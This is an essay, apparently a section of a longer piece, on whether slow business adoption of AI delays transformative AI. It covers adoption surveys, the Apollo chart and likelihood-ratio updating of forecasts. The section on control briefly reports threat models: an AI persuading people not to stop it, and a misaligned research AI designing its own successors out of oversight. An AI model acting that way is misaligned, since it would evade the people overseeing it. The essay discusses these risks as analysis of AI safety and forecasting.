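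Automating AI research requires less of this kind of data than automating most other work. AI companies can record their own researchers, run the experiments and check many of the results automatically. Slow adoption could therefore delay AI that can do the work of nurses and managers by years without much delaying AI that can do AI research.

Political reaction is the third link, and slow adoption could make the capability arrive sooner. If AI spread quickly and put many people out of work, voters might demand limits on its development. If it spread slowly, AI companies could continue developing it for longer without much opposition. Alexander sees a 50% chance that some AI disaster will frighten the public, on the scale of the 11 September attacks, before AI becomes impossible to stop. One counterargument is that people will be slow to put AI in charge of dangerous systems, so it might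 reach superintelligence in a laboratory without any such warning.

Some of the pressure for a slowdown comes from within AI companies rather than from AI's visible effects. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes for a slowdown. In November he proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that this measure has drawbacks but that he was eager to work on shared measures. Both companies are responding to what happens inside their own laboratories, which does not depend on how many firms use AI.

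A political decision could easily outweigh the other two links. Alexander puts the chance of a well-designed pause agreed by the United States and China at about 40%, and thinks it could mean a delay of 20 to 50 years. His dates for AGI assume that no such pause happens, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so neither set is a forecast that accounts for politics.

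### Which outcomes need wide adoption

Whether slow adoption delays transformative AI therefore depends on which outcome makes it transformative.

| Outcome | Who has to adopt AI |
|---|---|
| Much faster growth in output | Most of the economy, including its slow sectors |
| Automated AI research | A few AI companies |
| Automated research in other fields | Laboratories, and often regulators and manufacturers |
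| Loss of human control | Disputed; perhaps only AI companies and governments |
| Military advantage | Armed forces and their suppliers |

Growth is the clearest case because GDP counts what the whole economy produces, and Cowen's arithmetic applies to all of it. New companies built around AI could replace slow ones without anyone having to persuade old firms to change. But the new companies' AI would still have to do a large share of the work, which is also a form of adoption.

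Research outside AI is in between. An AI can propose a drug in an afternoon, but somebody has to make it and test it on patients. Alexander raises the objection that new technology usually depends on many people tinkering with the previous generation, so if each generation takes more than a year to spread, even a superintelligence could not fit a century of progress into one year. Slow diffusion would then limit invention itself. He doubts the limit is firm, since technology already advances many orders of magnitude faster than in the ancient world.

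On the question of control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, which is a property of the model, from its power, which people grant it. They think people can keep an AI as a tool under human oversight however capable it is, and that companies have good commercial reasons to do so. Slow adoption would then help protect against losing control. Alexander thinks losing control probably requires either superhuman AI in wide use or a much stronger AI used to some unknown extent. His median estimate for the point of no return is ten years after AGI. The fastest route he sees is an AI so persuasive that people choose not to stop it, which might require almost no adoption by firms.

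The AI Futures Project worries about an earlier stage, when a company lets a misaligned AI that does research design its own successors. Only one company has to do this, so national surveys would not detect it. Statistics on how much AI-led research people actually oversee might. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such statistics, along with how much of the research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power.

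Military advantage depends even less on AI adoption by businesses, though armed forces are themselves large bureaucracies with slow procurement. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, but these show only that it has bought AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, but they argue that a lead of a few months between countries matters little, because models and know-how spread quickly and the benefits take decades to arrive. That is reasonable if research continues at roughly its present speed. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and the country behind might not have time to catch up.

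## How far should a new adoption figure move a timeline estimate?

The Census Bureau publishes a new AI adoption rate every two weeks, and hardly any of these figures should noticeably change a timeline estimate. A figure is evidence that transformative AI is near only if that figure would be less likely if transformative AI were far away, and even a very surprising figure may not meet this condition.

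### The likelihood ratio

Suppose "near" means within five years and "far" means later than that. The likelihood ratio of a figure is

ratio = probability of the figure if transformative AI is near ÷ probability of the figure if it is far

and a forecaster uses it by multiplying:

new odds = old odds × ratio.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster starts with even odds that transformative AI is near rather than far. A survey then shows AI use falling among large firms, a result the forecaster thinks had a 16% chance if transformative AI is near and a 20% chance if it is far. The ratio of those chances is 0.8, so the odds become 0.8 to 1, and the forecaster's probability that transformative AI is near falls from 50% to about 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8).

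| Chance of the figure if near | Chance if far | Ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 20% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.95% | 1% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |

The figure in the second row would be very surprising, because it had at most a one in a hundred chance of appearing. But it changes the forecaster's estimate by only one percentage point, because it was about equally unlikely whether timelines are short or long.

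The same method works for real forecasts, which spread their probability over many years. Forethought's essay on broad timelines uses a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made before the group's November update. In that forecast, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Suppose a new adoption figure is 0.8 times as likely if this AI arrives in the first two terms as it is otherwise. Multiplying the first two probabilities by 0.8 and rescaling all four to total 100% gives 26%, 32%, 15% and 27%. The median stays in the second term.

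### The Apollo chart of September 2025

In early September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, with a chart of AI use by firm size based on the BTOS. Among firms with more than 250 employees, AI use had peaked at about 14% and then fallen to about 12%. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, concluded that the data were "starting to show a slowdown" among large companies.

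Others went further. Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in Fortune's *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again* that big companies were backpedalling on error-prone AI, and Kahn (2025) included the decline in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, a newsletter about a possible crash. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* quoted a finance professor who shared the chart and wrote that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered", but the article itself called the decline small and perhaps temporary.

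The line for large firms was based on few responses. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees supplied around 440 of the roughly 20,000 responses per wave in late 2025, or about 2.2%. In a simple random sample of that size, a rate of 13% has a 90% margin of error of plus or minus 2.6 points. Apollo averaged six waves, which reduces the margin to 1.1 points, or 1.5 points for the change between two separate averages. A fall of two points slightly exceeds that margin. However, the BTOS's weighting widens the margin, and measuring from the highest point on a line tends to exaggerate any fall. Chance could have produced some of the decline but probably not all of it.

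A change in respondents may explain more. The Census Bureau replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, close to the peak of Apollo's line, so the final points on the chart averaged old respondents with new ones. When the Bureau adjusts for firms that don't reply, it groups all firms with 20 or more employees into one size class. If fewer very large firms answered in the new sample, the measured rate would have fallen without any firm giving up AI. This is only a possibility, and the next replacement, in July 2026, barely moved the national rate, although that rate mostly reflects small firms.

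The survey question also still covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services. About 30% of large firms said yes to the broader question by February 2026, so many were probably already using AI in the summer of 2025 in ways the chart didn't capture.

There may have been a real pause too. Allen found that growth slowed in most large industries around the second quarter of 2025, though not in finance, where use rose 127% over the year to September.

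The 16% and 20% in the example above could come from a mixture of causes like these. Suppose noise and the new sample had a 14% chance of producing such a fall whichever hypothesis is true, and a real retreat by large firms had a 2% chance if transformative AI is near and a 6% chance if it is far. Adding the probabilities gives 16% if it is near and 20% if it is far. Someone certain that the retreat was real would use a ratio of one third and cut their belief that transformative AI is near from 50% to 25%. Allowing for noise and the new sample brings the ratio back to 0.8.

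In Willison's averages, AI use among large firms rose steadily during 2026 and reached 40.7% by early October. The Bureau stopped asking about their use of AI in production, so nobody can say whether that recovered. Meanwhile, AI capabilities began improving faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports their earlier estimate that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. In April, Kokotajlo revised this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone who had lengthened a capability timeline because of the chart had moved it in the wrong direction.

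### Capability and impact need separate ratios

A figure can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a capability timeline and a different ratio for an impact timeline. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 94.6% reported no change in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7% reported none two years later, although many more firms were using AI by then. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would have predicted much the same answers as someone who expects one in 2045, since neither forecast required ordinary firms to have changed their staffing by February 2026. But the result is a little more likely if AI takes a long time to spread.

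This example uses the previous section's sum of capability date and diffusion gap, again with invented numbers. Suppose the capability arrives in either 2030 or 2040 and the gap is either 5 or 15 years, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose also that the flat employment result had a 60% chance if the gap is short and a 90% chance if it is long.

| Capability | Gap | Impact | Probability before | Probability after |
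|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 years | 2035 | 25% | 20% |
| 2030 | 15 years | 2045 | 25% | 30% |
| 2040 | 5 years | 2045 | 25% | 20% |
| 2040 | 15 years | 2055 | 25% | 30% |

The chance that the capability arrives in 2030 stays at 50% after the new adoption figure. The chance of an impact by 2040 falls from 25% to 20%, and the average impact date moves from 2045 to 2046.

A forecaster who agrees with Dwarkesh Patel that low use reflects missing abilities would also lower their probability for 2030. So two people can accept the same figure and reasonably update different timelines. Independent evidence of what AI can do should affect how they divide the update between those timelines. If a model demonstrably does a job well and employers still don't use it, missing ability becomes a less likely explanation for low use, and a long gap between capability and adoption becomes a more likely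 one.

### Which measures distinguish the hypotheses

The table ranks five measures by how differently the two hypotheses predict them, with the most useful for a capability timeline first.

| Measure | If transformative AI is near | If it is far |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside AI research | AI does a growing share of the research, and progress speeds up | AI helps, but progress stays near its historical pace |
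| Length of work delegated without supervision | Keeps doubling every few months, from days to weeks | Levels off |
| Use by new firms | New firms need far fewer people than old ones for the same output | New firms use AI for much the same tasks as old ones |
| Hours assisted | Rises, perhaps faster | Rises |
| Share of firms using AI | Rises | Rises |

The use of AI in AI research comes first because most people who expect transformative AI within five years expect AI to automate much of that research along the way. If they are right, this automation should already be visible. METR's assessment of Anthropic led all the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's November update to move their estimates to 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues. A business survey could not reasonably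 have moved their estimates that way. But outsiders depend on a few companies that choose what evidence to release.

The length of delegated work comes second. A person who gives a model a three-day job and accepts the result has tested it on real work, and long timelines usually imply that models will keep failing at such jobs. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues still called METR's benchmark of coding tasks the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding. By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred the speed-up that engineers get from AI. Records of real delegation have a further weakness, which is that tasks can get longer simply because people become bolder about delegating.

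Adoption figures for new firms would deserve more weight if the data were better. Low use among these firms would be fairly good evidence that AI can't do the work, but surveys haven't yet separated the effect of a firm's age from that of its industry. Comparing staff numbers at firms founded since 2025 with those at older firms of similar revenue in the same industry would be much more informative.

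Hours assisted is a better measure than a count of users because it reflects how much each person uses AI. But both hypotheses predict that it will rise, and by similar amounts over the next year or two. The RPS is also poor at recording long jobs delegated to AI, which might help distinguish the hypotheses.

The share of firms using AI should move a timeline estimate the least. The BTOS counts a firm as using AI if it used it even once in two weeks, and a cheap, moderately useful tool would eventually spread to most firms even if AI never became transformative. The share's likelihood ratio for capability is close to 1 for almost any value it could plausibly take next year.

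For an impact timeline, hours assisted should move to the top, since AI can't change the whole economy while doing a small share of its work. New firms come next because they could spread AI by replacing old ones. Use inside AI research drops to fourth because it affects impact mainly by making the capability arrive sooner. The share of firms using AI stays last, though it would become informative if it stopped rising well below the level that a large impact requires.

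### Checks to make first

Before choosing a ratio, a forecaster should check that the figure measures a change in AI use. The Census Bureau reworded its survey question in November 2025, which nearly doubled its reported adoption rate within weeks. Private indices also change their methods, often with less notice. In the summer of 2025, Ramp reported a 0.5% fall in business adoption, but the fall shrank after Ramp improved the way it identifies AI spending, according to its *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025).

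Confidence intervals matter most for single industries and size classes. The Census Bureau withholds a BTOS estimate if its standard error is more than half the estimate, but a published rate of 10% for a small industry could still have a standard error of almost five points and a 90% interval from about 2% to 18%.

The sample needs a separate check, because the standard error doesn't measure shifts in the kind of firm that replies. The Bureau draws a new BTOS sample every summer, so a change in the trend around July or August is especially suspect. It also helps to check that two figures cover the same firms. Lichtenberg's article gave 3.7% for September 2023 and 9.2% for the second quarter of 2025 as the rates for large firms, but these are evidently the rates for firms of all sizes.

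Several figures pointing the same way may be one piece of evidence. Lichtenberg's article set Apollo's chart beside an MIT survey published the month before, which found that 95% of generative AI pilots at large companies were failing. With Ramp's dip, that made three discouraging results in one summer. If each had a ratio of 0.8 and they were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, which would lower a 50% estimate to 34%. If all three reflected the same disappointment with one generation of products, the right ratio would be nearer 0.8, and the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

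The last check is whether the forecast already assumed the trend. A panel of experts convened by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. If the panel meant roughly what the RPS measures, the share would have to grow by about 30% a year from 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. A reading of 8.2% a year later would look like rapid growth in a headline, but it would match that pace, so it should not change the timeline estimate of anyone who shares the panel's view.

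Even fast growth can be a reason to lengthen a timeline if it is slower than the timeline assumed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario's predictions. The measures they could quantify were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. AI was improving quickly by ordinary standards, but a reader who had taken the scenario's dates literally should have moved them back. The result also depended on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% even before the revision.

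### Did past forecasters misjudge capability or uptake?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He included his own predictions and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions.

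| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
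| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | No large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Forecasters therefore underestimated both capability and uptake, but capability by much more. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, so AI got close to that level more than three years early. Revenue reached its forecast level about five months early. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

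Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on tests of computer use and software engineering. Their only large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 points. One-year forecasts of capability can evidently be good, and the large errors in Todd's collection mostly involve longer periods or the unusually fast progress of 2026.

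There is less evidence on uptake. Todd's list has only two measures of it, and one of them, revenue, can grow because a few customers spend a lot. Correctly predicting no large effect on GDP also took little skill, since the same prediction would have been right in almost any earlier year.

Even so, the pattern favours a longer diffusion gap than forecasters expected. If the use of AI at work closely followed its ability, the large surprise in mathematics and coding should have produced a larger surprise in the share of tasks done with AI. A forecaster who had expected slower progress on both should bring the capability date forward and lengthen the gap, so the impact date moves less than either. But mathematics may be a poor guide to office work, in which case both the gap and the capability date for most jobs need less adjustment.

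Todd also predicted that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, and thinks this could still be on track. If he was forecasting the RPS measure, as seems likely, the share would have to nearly double between the second quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. That growth rate is well above the panel's 30% a year, so a result near 12% would be significant new evidence about uptake.
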